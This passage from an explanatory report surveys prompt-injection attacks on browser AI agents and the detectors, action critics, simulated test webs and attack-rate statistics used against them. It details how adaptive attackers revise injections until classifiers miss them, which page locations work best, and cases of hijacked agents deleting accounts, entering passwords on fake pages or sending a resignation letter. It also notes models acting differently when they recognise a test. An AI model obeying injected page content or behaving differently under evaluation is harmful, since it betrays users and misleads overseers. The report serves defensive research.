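| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80.0 (45.9%) | 79.5 (33.3%) | 83.2 (26.4%) | 78.7 (28.1%) |
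| GPT-5.4 nano | 78.0 (48.4%) | 71.8 (28.8%) | 78.4 (39.5%) | 37.5 (6.7%) |

BrowseSafe-Guard consists of the researchers' own two small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. It has an advantage because they trained it on other pairs from the same benchmark, while the general-purpose models received only a written policy. Its low cost may matter as much as its accuracy. Computing costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models.

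The general-purpose models' results show how hard it is to catch attacks without flagging clean pages. GPT-6 Astra's scores imply that it caught more than 96% of the injections in each text format, but it also flagged about one clean page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 raised far fewer false alarms but missed about a fifth of the attacks in the HTML it assessed.

A detector may also catch an attack in one format and miss it in another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in the best of three text formats, and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three counted. A browser could therefore check all three, but it would also get the false alarms from each.

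These scores probably overstate how many injections a detector would catch on the open web. The researchers considered only pages that an existing classifier or a set of text patterns had flagged. Three models then voted twice on each page, and the researchers kept it only if at least four of the six votes identified an injection. The benchmark would therefore exclude an attack subtle enough to fool those models. GPT-5.5 was both a voter and one of the detectors tested.

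Chen and colleagues also had 15 of the models carry out a user's task on the attacked pages. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack in the separate detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 on about 2%. The instruction to finish everything without pausing for confirmation probably encouraged compliance, and the test also counted partial compliance. Even so, the result is a good reason to have a separate classifier that can stop the agent, because a planner that can recognise an injection may still follow it.

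### False alarms and rare attacks

Half the pages in these tests contain an injection, but on the web the proportion is presumably tiny. This changes what a flag means, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose one page in 10,000 carries an injection, and a classifier catches 99% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of clean pages. Among a million pages there are 100 injections, of which the classifier catches 99. There are also 999,900 clean pages, and it flags 9,999 of them. The chance that a flagged page really contains an injection is therefore

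99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%.

So more than 99% of the flags are false, even though the classifier correctly labels 99% of pages with an injection and 99% of pages without one. If one page in 100 carried an injection, about half the flags would be correct.

If the browser blocked every flagged page, it would stop 99 of the 100 attacks, but many legitimate tasks would fail. An agent that visits 30 clean pages would have about a 26% chance of at least one wrongful block, assuming the errors are independent. If the browser showed warnings instead, the user would decide whether to continue, but would see about 101 false warnings for every real one. Roesner and Kohlbrenner noted that people pay less attention to confirmation requests when they are frequent. The user would probably be dismissing warnings out of habit by the time a real attack appeared.

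A flag can instead trigger a more careful check. Zhang and colleagues propose sending borderline pages to a slower model that reasons better. In the example, if that model had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm the flags on 98 real injections and only 100 clean pages. About half the remaining flags would then be correct, which makes blocking much more reasonable. The two models may well misjudge the same pages, though, so the improvement would be smaller. Zhang and colleagues also suggest making later checks on the agent's actions stricter when a page is in doubt, so that the user is interrupted only if the agent tries something risky.

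Data collection for BrowseSafe++ gives some idea of how common false alarms are in practice. After duplicates were removed, there were 1,092,957 suspicious pages, and the three models confirmed injections in only 58,036 of them (5.3%). The deployed classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, so at most roughly a tenth of its flags led to a confirmed injection. The 5.3% figure measures neither the classifier's accuracy, since many candidates came from the cruder text patterns, nor how common injections are on the web, since every page in the pool was already under suspicion.

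### When the attacker adapts

An attacker who knows a classifier is checking pages can keep revising the injection until it gets through. BrowseSafe-Adapt, the attack framework that Chen and colleagues built on their benchmark, automates this. It places an injection from the benchmark in a sandbox with a user's task, made-up private data and the tools the agent needs. A verifier checks the agent's answer and any changes the agent made against a fixed definition of success. If the attack fails, one model reviews what went wrong and another uses the review to revise the injection. The framework occasionally returns to older attempts to avoid getting stuck on one approach. It stops when the attack works or after 64 attempts.

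The researchers ran it on 1,024 tasks against each of seven agents. The original injections succeeded on no more than 4.0% of tasks. The revised injections succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 93%, was about as vulnerable as the much smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which fits Shi and colleagues' warning that capability does not guarantee security.

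Next, the researchers put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The classifier blocked 94.5% of the pages when they contained their original injections. But after eight attempts, the adaptive attacker had succeeded on 60% of tasks, compared with 79% without the classifier. After 64 attempts, it had succeeded on 84% with the classifier and 94% without it. In nearly all the successful attacks, the revised page had passed the classifier. The classifier raised the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each failure as 64 attempts.

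The classifier also flagged 6.9% of clean pages and reduced the agent's completion rate on pages without attacks from 97.9% to 91.2%.

A real attacker cannot watch a stranger's agent fail and then ask it to try again, but anyone with access to the same product can practise on their own account before publishing the injection, unless the vendor notices. The experiment also added only a classifier, without origin limits or a separate model to check the agent's actions.

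### Vetting each action

Chrome's User Alignment Critic, which Google built with Gemini, performs that last check by judging whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal. If a user asks for a summary of her unread email and an injected message causes the planner to propose sending some of her mail to an outside address, the critic can compare "send a message" with "summarise my email" and veto the action without any information about the injection.

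The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so a page cannot poison it directly. A critic that reread the whole inbox would also receive the injection and might follow it too. The critic's isolation is a deterministic defence because code controls what enters its input, but its verdict is probabilistic because it comes from a model.

The attacker may still influence the critic through the planner's proposals, which can include an email recipient or form text that came from the page. Parker doesn't list the metadata the critic receives. More detail about the action would help the critic judge it, but would also give the attacker more room to mislead the critic.

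Isolation also leaves the critic with less context. Suppose the user asks the agent to reply to a supplier and attach the contract, but an injected message makes the planner use the attacker's address instead of the supplier's. The action still matches the user's request to email a contract. To detect the wrong address, the critic would need the correct one, which may appear only in the emails it cannot read. Parker answers that the critic's job is simpler than the planner's because it only has to approve or reject actions. That helps when an action is plainly unrelated to the task, but much less when a single detail is wrong.

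Google also advises other developers to have critics check that an action uses personal information only where the tool strictly needs it. A restaurant booking, for instance, might need the user's name and telephone number but not her home address. The critic can often judge this from the request and the proposed action alone.

After a veto, the critic sends feedback to the planner, which tries to form a better plan. This lets the agent recover from an ordinary mistake or a wrongful veto without interrupting the user. But the planner may still have the injection in its input when it tries again, and could propose the same theft in a form that looks more relevant to the task. If the planner fails repeatedly, it can return control to the user, though Parker does not say how many failures Chrome allows first.

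Berschadski told business customers in August 2026 that the critic vetoes a hijacked agent's action "instantly". Neither he nor Parker gives a figure for how often the critic approves a harmful action or blocks a useful one.

The critic also has nothing to veto when an attacker only wants to change what the agent tells the user. An injected review could get the agent to recommend a bad product without making it click anything unusual. BrowseSafe-Adapt found such attacks easier against every agent it tested. With GPT-5.5, its attacks succeeded on 81% of tasks where the attacker only wanted to change the answer, but on 29% of those where the agent had to change something in an application.

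## How red teams build test sites and search for attacks

To find injections that a classifier would miss, BrowseSafe-Adapt needed a sandbox where injections could succeed harmlessly and a way to improve the ones that failed. Vendors need both on a larger scale to red-team a whole browser agent. The sandbox has to resemble the web closely enough that the agent behaves as it would for a real user, and the search method has to find attacks that nobody on the team has thought of.

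### Chrome's mirror dimension

The public web is a poor place to test a browser agent. Google's tests run continuously and involve thousands of actions on hundreds of sites. If a site changes between two runs, engineers cannot tell whether the agent or the site caused a different result. The agent might also send a real message or place a real order, and anything it leaves behind, such as an item in a basket, could affect the next run. In late 2026, Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* described the Chrome team's alternative, a synthetic web with thousands of simulated sites. These include social networks, shops and banking pages, according to Infobae's *Qué es la “dimensión espejo” de Google* (2026).

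Suppose a tester asks the agent to download the latest episode of a podcast from her YouTube account. She gives no address, so the model infers it, www.youtube.com. The agent uses headless Chrome (Chrome without a visible window) inside gVisor, a sandbox that isolates programs from the machine they run on. When Chrome tries to connect to YouTube, the sandbox captures the connection before it reaches the internet and passes it to a local proxy. The proxy responds with a generated site, but the browser still has YouTube's real address.

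Chrome is designed to prevent this kind of interception, because a criminal on a public network could use it to impersonate a bank. The browser requires each secure site to present a certificate, signed by an authority the browser trusts, that proves the server represents that address. Google's proxy cannot present YouTube's certificate, so Chrome would normally show an error. To avoid this, the engineers created their own certificate authority and configured the sandboxed browser to trust it. The proxy then issues a certificate for each site as the agent requests it. Unencrypted connections would need no certificates, but Chrome would label those pages "Not Secure". An attacker on the network cannot use the same method against ordinary users, because adding a trusted authority to someone's computer requires administrative access to it.

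Language models build the sites. A person describes the tasks users should be able to complete, and a research agent turns the description into a specification. For a shop, the specification might include product filters, a basket that keeps its contents, discount codes and a checkout with several steps. A builder agent writes the code. Critic agents then test the site through Chrome's developer tools, which let them take screenshots, click and type. They check, for example, that forms reject invalid entries and that pages display properly on screens of different sizes. If they find a fault, the builder fixes it and they check again, since a fix sometimes causes a new problem.

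Because Google controls the server, its engineers can add an injection at any step of a task. They can put it in visible text, an image, a response from a WebMCP tool or an accessibility label, which normally describes part of a page to a screen reader. Testing only visible text would miss attacks that use the other routes. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked general-purpose AI agents in more than 50 simulated environments. Injections succeeded more often in the agents' tools than in the content the agents read, such as emails. The researchers suggest that agents trust that content less because they treat it as more external.

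According to Infobae, Google told the press that the agents it tests in the mirror dimension have no cyber capabilities and that it wants to open the environment to its other research teams.

### Hiding the test from the model

A model that detects signs of a test may behave differently than it would on the web, which researchers call eval awareness. Much of the mirror dimension's design is meant to remove those signs. The engineers did not host every synthetic site under one test domain because the address would have revealed the test. They also found that prompts directing the agent to a sandbox address made models aware of the evaluation. Sites that seemed static or half-finished had the same effect, which is why the critics are so thorough.

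Engineers originally chose which attack to inject by adding a parameter to the page's address, but this parameter also often revealed the test to models, according to Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026). The engineers now put the attack's identifier in a request header, a part of the browser's message to the server that does not appear in the address. The server reads the header and injects the attack into the page.

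Eval awareness can bias a test in either direction. If the model becomes more careful when it recognises a test, the red team will underestimate how often attacks succeed on the web. If the model concludes that its actions have no real consequences, it may do things it would otherwise refuse, and the red team will overestimate the danger. Criminals have already tried to exploit the second tendency. Mediasat says a group called Aur0ra repeatedly told the coding agent Cursor that the malicious operations were a simulation.

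Google's account describes the clues its engineers found and removed, but not how often models still recognise the current version as a test. Some clues may be hard to remove. The site uses YouTube's address but is a reconstruction, so a model that knows the real YouTube well could notice that something is missing.

### Testing an agent on approved sites

Many companies let their agents visit only domains on an approved list. Published benchmarks usually put their attack pages on other domains, which these agents cannot open. If a tester adds the benchmark's domains to the list, she is no longer testing the policy the company uses.

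*IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that adds attacks to pages from an agent's approved sites. For example, when the agent opens a page on its company's wiki, the request goes to the real server, and the proxy inserts an injection into the returned page without changing the copy on the server. The agent receives the genuine page from the approved address, plus text that anyone able to edit the wiki could have written.

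The tool has a library of 820 attack texts from six published benchmarks. The tester can hide a text in a code comment, make it invisible with styling or blend it into ordinary prose, and can place it at any of six points in the page, for a total of 14,760 combinations. She can find out whether an agent's resistance depends on the text, its disguise or its position by changing one setting at a time.

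This approach is much easier to set up than a synthetic web, and it uses real pages. But the proxy passes the agent's requests on unchanged, so if an injection causes the agent to delete a wiki page, the real page is deleted. The site may also change between runs, so testers can't always repeat an experiment exactly. The tool therefore seems best suited to agents that mostly read, or to accounts set aside for testing.

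A good result would also be weak evidence, because the attack texts are a fixed, public list and the tool does not revise a text that fails. The tool works only on HTML pages, with PDFs and text inside images left for later versions. The paper reports no attacks on real agents.

### Recognising a successful attack

The agent's final message is poor evidence of whether an attack worked. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that agents built on two popular frameworks, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK, frequently carried out a harmful action and only then refused to do it. A tester who read only the refusal would wrongly count the attack as a failure.

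IPI-proxy uses a tracker, a small server that records every request it receives. Many injections in its library tell the agent to send data to an outside address, which the tester can replace with the tracker's address. A request to the tracker then shows that the agent obeyed, so the tester does not need access to the agent's internal workings. However, the tracker misses attacks that change an account's settings or distort an answer without contacting an outside server.

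On a simulated site, the tester can inspect the outcome directly. Chen, Liu and colleagues write a check for each attack, which can search the environment's records to see, for example, whether an unauthorised payment went through. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) take a similar approach to training in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*. Their system uses language models to clone real websites, then uses ordinary code to check whether the agent has completed a task on the clone. Checking a database with code is deterministic, whereas a model that reads a record of the agent's actions can misjudge what happened.

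### Varying known attacks

Chrome's automated search starts with a diverse set of attacks written by security researchers, and language models then produce variations on them. According to Mediasat, this generates more than 1,000 variants a day for each engineer in the mirror dimension, compared with a few dozen by hand. Mediasat doesn't report how many of the variants beat Chrome's defences or how many differ from each other in more than wording.

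Parker writes that the team prioritises channels with a broad reach, such as social media posts and adverts, and attacks that could cause lasting harm, such as fraudulent payments and credential theft. An attacker with an obscure website has to wait for agents to visit, but one advert can appear on many popular sites. A fraudulent payment is harder to undo than a bad restaurant recommendation.

The worst outcomes, though sensible to prioritise, are not always the easiest to achieve. Chen, Liu and colleagues found agents more vulnerable in email, messaging and calendar applications than in payment, shopping and travel-booking ones. In the second group, agents often ignored obvious injections. A red team that focused too heavily on payments could spend much of its effort where agents are already cautious.

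A model that rewrites a known attack will probably produce variants that rely on the same idea, so a defence that can recognise that idea may stop all of them. To find attacks based on a different idea, the search needs a way to learn from how the target responds.

### Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained to find injections that work against Atlas's browser agent. While it is still reasoning, the attacker can send a candidate injection to a simulator, which runs the target agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection and can repeat the process several times before committing to a final version.

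OpenAI trains the attacker with reinforcement learning, which Anthropic also uses to make Claude resist injections. The attacker uses the simulator's feedback to revise an injection during each attempt, and training over many attempts updates the model so that it starts its next search with better injections.

Reinforcement learning suits this task because the rewards are sparse and delayed. If the attacker's goal is to make the agent send an email, the agent has to come across the injection, abandon the user's task, open a new message, fill it in and send it. The attack's success is clear only at the end, and most attempts never get that far. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the outcome, whereas training on examples would require successful attacks that the team does not yet have. Suppose five of 1,000 attempts succeed. Training makes the choices behind those five more likely,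 so the next 1,000 attempts should contain more successes.

The method has trouble if every attempt fails, because it has no success to reinforce. The simulator should help here, since its record of a failed attempt might show that the agent started to follow the injection and stopped halfway. The attacker can then work on the point where the agent stopped.

OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because it can read the target's full reasoning, which it does not show to users. Two failed attacks can look identical from outside, since the agent finishes the user's task in both cases. The reasoning might show that the agent paid no attention to the first injection, but seriously considered the second and rejected it because of one suspicious detail. OpenAI's attacker would know to keep the second injection and change that detail, whereas an outsider would have to find this out by trial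 and error.

OpenAI hopes that this advantage, together with its computing power, will let it find attacks before criminals do. The advantage depends on the written reasoning staying private and being a good guide to why the model acted as it did. OpenAI also expects its attacker to improve as the underlying models do, though outsiders will have better models too.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker put a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and followed the instruction injected in it. It sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter and never wrote the out-of-office reply. As with the supplier's enquiry, the agent treated an email as a source of authoritative instructions rather than only as material for its task.

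Origin limits would probably not have prevented this attack, because the task required access to the user's mail. An alignment critic might have vetoed the resignation as unrelated to announcing an absence. OpenAI says its agents are designed to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email, but it does not say whether the agent asked in the demonstration.

The demonstration shows one attack on a version of Atlas that OpenAI has since hardened. According to OpenAI, the attacker can find attacks that unfold over tens or hundreds of steps, while most earlier automated systems found simpler failures, such as making an agent produce a particular phrase or call a single tool. The company does not report how many attacks it found, how often they succeeded or how much computing it took to find them.

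### MUZZLE and the outsider's position

Academic researchers have published much more detailed results, though on less well-defended agents. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated red-teaming system from Northeastern University and Mozilla. The system acts as an attacker who can post on websites as an ordinary user. The attacker can also run a copy of the agent and read the messages between the agent and its language model, but not any reasoning that the model's provider keeps hidden.

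The tests took place in the Zoo, a simulated web of connected applications. *From the Wild Web to the Zoo*, which introduces it, explains that a security test must preserve the complexity of the real web but also be reproducible, which the real web is not. Each application resets to the same state before every run, and an agent can move between applications as it would between real sites.

MUZZLE first runs the agent on a harmless task, such as browsing a marketplace and asking about an item, and records what the agent reads and does. It ranks the places where an outsider could add text by how visible they are to the agent, what permissions the outsider would need and how much text would fit. MUZZLE also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to show how the site works.

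Next, MUZZLE puts a harmless placeholder in the most promising place and runs the task again to see where it appears in the model's input. It can then test many injections without rerunning the whole task, by putting each one in that input and asking the model only for its next step. It runs the whole task with any injection that looks promising. If the attack fails, MUZZLE uses a judge model to find the cause. It rewrites the injection if the agent received all of it but did not follow it, and tries another place if the agent received only part of it or none.

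Syros and colleagues tested two open-source agents, Browser Use and Agent-E, with three language models on four applications: a code repository, a forum, a marketplace and a database manager. They ran each attack goal five times in each configuration. They report 44 distinct successful attacks, all verified by a person. Their results also show 44 successful runs out of 100, so the figure seems to count successful runs, many of which pursued the same goal on the same site, rather than separate weaknesses.

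In another 27 runs, the agent adopted the attacker's goal but did not complete it. How the agents compare depends considerably on whether adopted or completed goals are counted, as the totals for the forum and the code repository show.

| Agent and model | Application | Runs | Adopted the attacker's goal | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use, GPT-4o | Forum | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| Browser Use, GPT-4.1 | Forum | 15 | 10 | 10 |
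| Browser Use, Qwen3-VL-32B | Forum | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Browser Use, GPT-4o | Code repository | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Agent-E, GPT-4o | Code repository | 15 | 9 | 7 |

On the forum, GPT-4o was the easiest model to divert but the least likely to finish the attack. It often returned to the user's task partway through, especially when the attack required an irreversible action, such as deleting an account. GPT-4.1 and Qwen completed every attack they began. Each model had only 15 runs, so small differences could be due to chance, but a test that stopped at the first wrong step would have given a misleading ranking.

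Agent-E's design made it harder to recover from an injection. One model plans the task and another operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so if an injection hijacks the second model, the planner gets no information about what that model is doing. Browser Use has a single model for both jobs, and that model sometimes detected that something had gone wrong.

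Injections on the forum, marketplace and code repository worked best in replies and comments. Any user can post these, and the agent has to read them to do its task. New forum posts worked badly because other posts soon buried them. These results support Chrome's decision to focus on user-generated content.

Three of the successful attacks crossed from one application to another. In two, a reply to a marketplace listing led the agent to delete a table of orders from a separate database. In the third, a comment in the code repository led it to delete the user's forum account. The agent signed in to the second application with user credentials it already had. These attacks show that an agent may not stay within the applications its task requires. Chrome's origin limits are meant to keep it there. In another attack, the agent entered the user's forum password on a fake login page in four of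 five runs with GPT-4o. Chrome addresses that risk by keeping stored passwords away from the model.

MUZZLE's injections succeeded in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for fixed templates from WASP, an earlier benchmark. The researchers chose goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack, then ran each method ten times on each of three applications. The 86.7% therefore measures how reliably a known attack works again, not how often MUZZLE finds one. The comparison still shows that these agents look much safer when a test uses only templates.

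Syros and colleagues also report that a representative successful run of the search took about 15 minutes. Setting up and resetting the simulated web took 36% of that time, and running the target agent took 35%. Generating and refining the injection took much less, so speeding up the test environment would shorten the search more than speeding up those steps.

None of the tested agents had dedicated defences against injection, and their models are well behind those in current products. The results show that an automated search can find serious attacks on its own, but they do not measure the security of Chrome or Claude in Chrome.

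### Fuzzing inside the browser

Fuzzing is an older software-testing technique in which a program generates many unusual inputs and checks for failures. Cohen (2025), in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*, applies it to prompt injection. His fuzzer starts with 248 page templates and uses a language model to change them. It opens each page in a new browser tab, activates the AI assistant and monitors what the assistant does. The language model then uses the result to write the next page. About 30% of attempts explore new templates, and the rest refine attacks that have done well.

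Each page contains a link or button that the assistant has no legitimate reason to click. If the assistant clicks it, the attack has succeeded. This test is simple and very unlikely to produce false positives, but it misses attacks that work without a click, such as one that gets the assistant to include a false claim in a summary.

Cohen gives results for three attacking models, each with 100 attempts. Llama 3.1 70B succeeded five times, Llama 3.3 70B eight times and an unnamed advanced model 15 times. The advanced model first succeeded on attempt 7, and the other two on attempts 18 and 23. This fits OpenAI's view that better models make better attackers, but the evidence is thin. Chance could easily explain the difference between five and eight successes. Cohen also calls the data illustrative, and the target was a simplified assistant he built for the purpose.

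The paper's abstract makes a much larger claim, that even the best-performing AI browsers and extensions failed in 58% to 74% of cases by the tenth round of fuzzing. These percentages are not measurements of real browsers. The body of the paper presents them as an "illustrative" model with "projected" success rates, and elsewhere says that the results do not reflect any particular product's security.

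The design is still useful for quick checks. Cohen reports that each attempt takes 10 to 13 seconds, so a developer could run hundreds in an hour or two after changing an assistant. MUZZLE is slower because it tests whole tasks, but it can find attacks that depend on several pages or applications, which a fuzzer testing one page at a time will miss.

### People and automated attackers

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to disagree about whether people or machines are better at finding attacks. Anthropic says human security researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at discovering creative attacks. OpenAI says its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in external reports.

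Both statements date from late 2025, and neither comes with data. Anthropic bases its statement on experience with its internal red team. The success rates in the same post come from its automated attacker, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for human attackers. OpenAI does not say how many new strategies its automated attacker found, how many people took part in the human campaign or how long they worked. If the campaign was short, the automated attacker may have found only what people would have found with more time.

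The statements could also both be true, since people could be better overall at inventing attacks while a machine still finds some that they missed. Neither company has published a fair comparison, in which people and the machine would attack the same agent with a similar budget, and the company would count the distinct attacks each found and how many both found.

Google's figures compare only speed. Suppose an engineer writes 36 attacks by hand and one in 12 works, which gives three successes. An automated system that generates 1,200 variants matches that if just one in 400 works. But if the system's three successes are versions of the same idea and the engineer's are not, the team learns more from the engineer's. Generating many attacks is most useful for testing how well a defence withstands variations of an attack the team already understands.

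The automated systems still rely heavily on people. Researchers have to write the first attacks for Chrome's search, and Syros and colleagues had a person verify MUZZLE's successes. Chen, Liu and colleagues built an automated attacker with more than 200 strategies, but people reviewed the attacks it produced and designed the checks for whether each had worked. Their whole project, including the simulated environments, took 17 red-teaming specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months and cost $120,000 in model access. Vendors also recruit people outside the company through contests and bug bounties, which pay researchers for the weaknesses they report.

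## What attack success rates do and do not show

Anthropic has published attack success rates (ASRs) for its browser agent since August 2025. With safeguards on, the rate has fallen from 11.2% to zero, but the test has changed several times. An ASR depends on what the attacker was trying to do, whether the attacker could adapt, how many attempts were allowed, which attempts the testers counted and which safeguards they turned on. Without those details, nobody can tell whether 1% in one test is better than 10% in another.

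### Anthropic's published rates

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reported the first figures, alongside the research preview of the extension. Testers ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic also tried four attack types specific to browsers, such as instructions in hidden form fields or tab titles. The new safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero, but Anthropic did not say how many it tried.

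In November 2025, Anthropic switched to an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the preview's safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The ASRs of three other models tested in the same way fell from 12.0–13.8% to 1.9–2.4%. The preview's safeguards had roughly halved the ASR in August but made little difference to Opus 4.5 in November. The adaptive attacker may have found ways round them, although the model and the test cases had probably changed too.

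The 2026 figures come from system cards, the safety and capability reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) covers 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers 110 scenarios. The table shows results for the 2026 models with extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it acts.

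| Date | Model | Test | Without safeguards | With the newest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Not named | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| August 2025 | Not named | Four browser-specific attack types | 35.7% | 0% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 scenarios, ten attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% |
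| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 129 scenarios, ten attempts each | 3.70% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |

The rates without safeguards do not fall steadily from one release to the next. Opus 4.8 came out six months after Opus 4.5 and has nearly four times its ASR, but the two models faced different attacks, so this doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is weaker. Even one model's rate can vary widely between tests. Anthropic's November chart put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 13.8% without safeguards, while *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) quotes a later Anthropic card that put the same model at 49.36%.

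Comparing attack success rates (ASRs) within one test is much safer than comparing them across tests. In the July test, Claude Mythos 5 had an ASR of 29.7% without safeguards and Claude Sonnet 5 had 0.93%, although Mythos 5 is the more powerful model. This supports Shi and colleagues' finding that a more capable model is not necessarily harder to hijack.

### Which safeguards were on

The zeros in July and September depend on auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. It combines prompt-injection classifiers, which Anthropic calls probes, with another classifier that can block dangerous actions. Anthropic tested it in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which can also control Chrome.

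The other column describes a configuration that no Cowork user has, because Cowork always runs the probes. Anthropic switched them off to measure the model by itself. Someone who uses Cowork without auto mode has the probes but not the action classifier, and neither card reports a browser ASR for that combination. That rate presumably lies between the figures in the two columns, which for Opus 4.8 are 0.08% and 31.5%.

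Anthropic's support page for Claude in Chrome says that the current configuration reduces the ASR for Opus 4.8 to "less than 0.08%". This figure almost certainly comes from the auto-mode result in the July card, where one success in 1,290 attempts (ten at each of 129 scenarios) gives a rate of 0.078%. The figure is the observed rate rounded up, although "less than" makes it sound like an upper limit.

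The July card also gives a 0.5% rate for Opus 4.8, which is the chance that a single attempt succeeds in an outside benchmark covering coding, tool use and computer use. Using this figure to claim that safeguards cut the rate from 31.5% to 0.5% would combine results from two different tests.

Some tests leave out protections that users have. In August 2025, Anthropic ran all its attacks in an experimental autonomous mode, where the agent rarely asked for confirmation. A user who reviewed each risky action might have stopped some of the attacks that succeeded.

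Safeguards can also raise the ASR. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that detects risky cybersecurity requests and passes them to the older Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's coding test, that classifier redirected 95% of the requests that received a valid answer. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the redirected requests and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% ASR that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1 therefore mostly measures Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

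Testers can also be wrong about which settings they used. Gray Swan, the security company that supplies some of Anthropic's automated attacks, found that runs labelled "without thinking" had allowed some Claude models to think. In computer-use tests, where the model operates a graphical interface, the July card reported an attack success rate of 0.39% for Opus 5 without thinking. The September card reports 3.57%, about nine times as high.

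### What the testers counted

As MUZZLE's results showed, an agent may adopt an attacker's goal without completing it. The gap between adopting and completing a goal was large in WASP, the benchmark that Syros and colleagues used for comparison. In WASP's best-known result, according to Saban, 58.3% of attacks got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to take an intermediate step towards the attacker's goal. Across all the models in the study, between 0% and 17% of attacks achieved the goal.

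The ASR also depends on which attacks are counted. In November 2025, Anthropic counted only those the agent encountered. Suppose testers plant 1,000 injections, and the agent reads 600 of them and obeys 12. The ASR is 2% if they count only the attacks encountered, but 1.2% if they count all the attacks planted. The first figure is a better measure of the model's resistance, and the second is closer to what an attacker would achieve. For the 2026 tests, Anthropic chose environments where the agent always encounters the attack, so the two rates are equal.

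The 2026 cards count successes in two ways, as a share of all attempts and as the number of scenarios where at least one attempt worked. The share can fall even when the number of scenarios does not. When Anthropic added its probes to Opus 4.8 in the July computer-use test, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from seven to eight out of 14. The increase of one scenario could easily be chance.

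### Repeated attempts

An ASR of 1.4% sounds low, but an attacker may be able to try many times. If each attempt had a 1.4% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

1 − (1 − 0.014)^100 ≈ 76%.

The attempts are probably not independent, because 1.4% is an average over environments that may differ greatly. At one extreme, every environment is equally vulnerable and the attacker succeeds in about 76% of them within 100 attempts. At the other, the attack always works in 1.4% of environments and never in the rest, so 100 attempts succeed in no more environments than one attempt would.

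Anthropic's July results fall between these extremes. With Opus 4.8 and no safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded. If attempts had been independent and equally likely to work in every scenario, ten attempts per scenario would have broken about 126 of the 129 scenarios (98%). They broke 81. Roughly half of all attempts worked in those scenarios, and none worked in the other 48. The pattern is stronger for Opus 5, whose 3.70% success rate would imply about 40 broken scenarios, but there were only 11.

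For computer use, VentureBeat reported from an earlier system card that a single attack attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly succeed within 25 tries. After 200 tries, however, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Repetition helped the attacker a great deal, but in some scenarios every attempt failed.

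Treating attempts as independent could also make the attacker look weaker than he is. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so his fiftieth attempt may be much better than his first. The average over all 100 attempts does not show that improvement.

Attempts against different users are not independent either. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the agents that read it all run the same model, an email that works on one will probably work on many others. At an average success rate of 1.4%, we would expect about 14 hijacked agents, but a particular email might hijack none or several hundred.

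Anthropic describes its automated attacks on coding and computer use as deliberately permissive, because the attacker can optimise against the exact scenarios in the test and try many times. Real attackers usually know less about their target, and repeated attempts increase the chance that someone notices. It is therefore reasonable to expect lower success rates in practice, although attackers who practise on their own accounts avoid some of the risk of being noticed.

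### What zero successes allow

A test with no successful attacks does not show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

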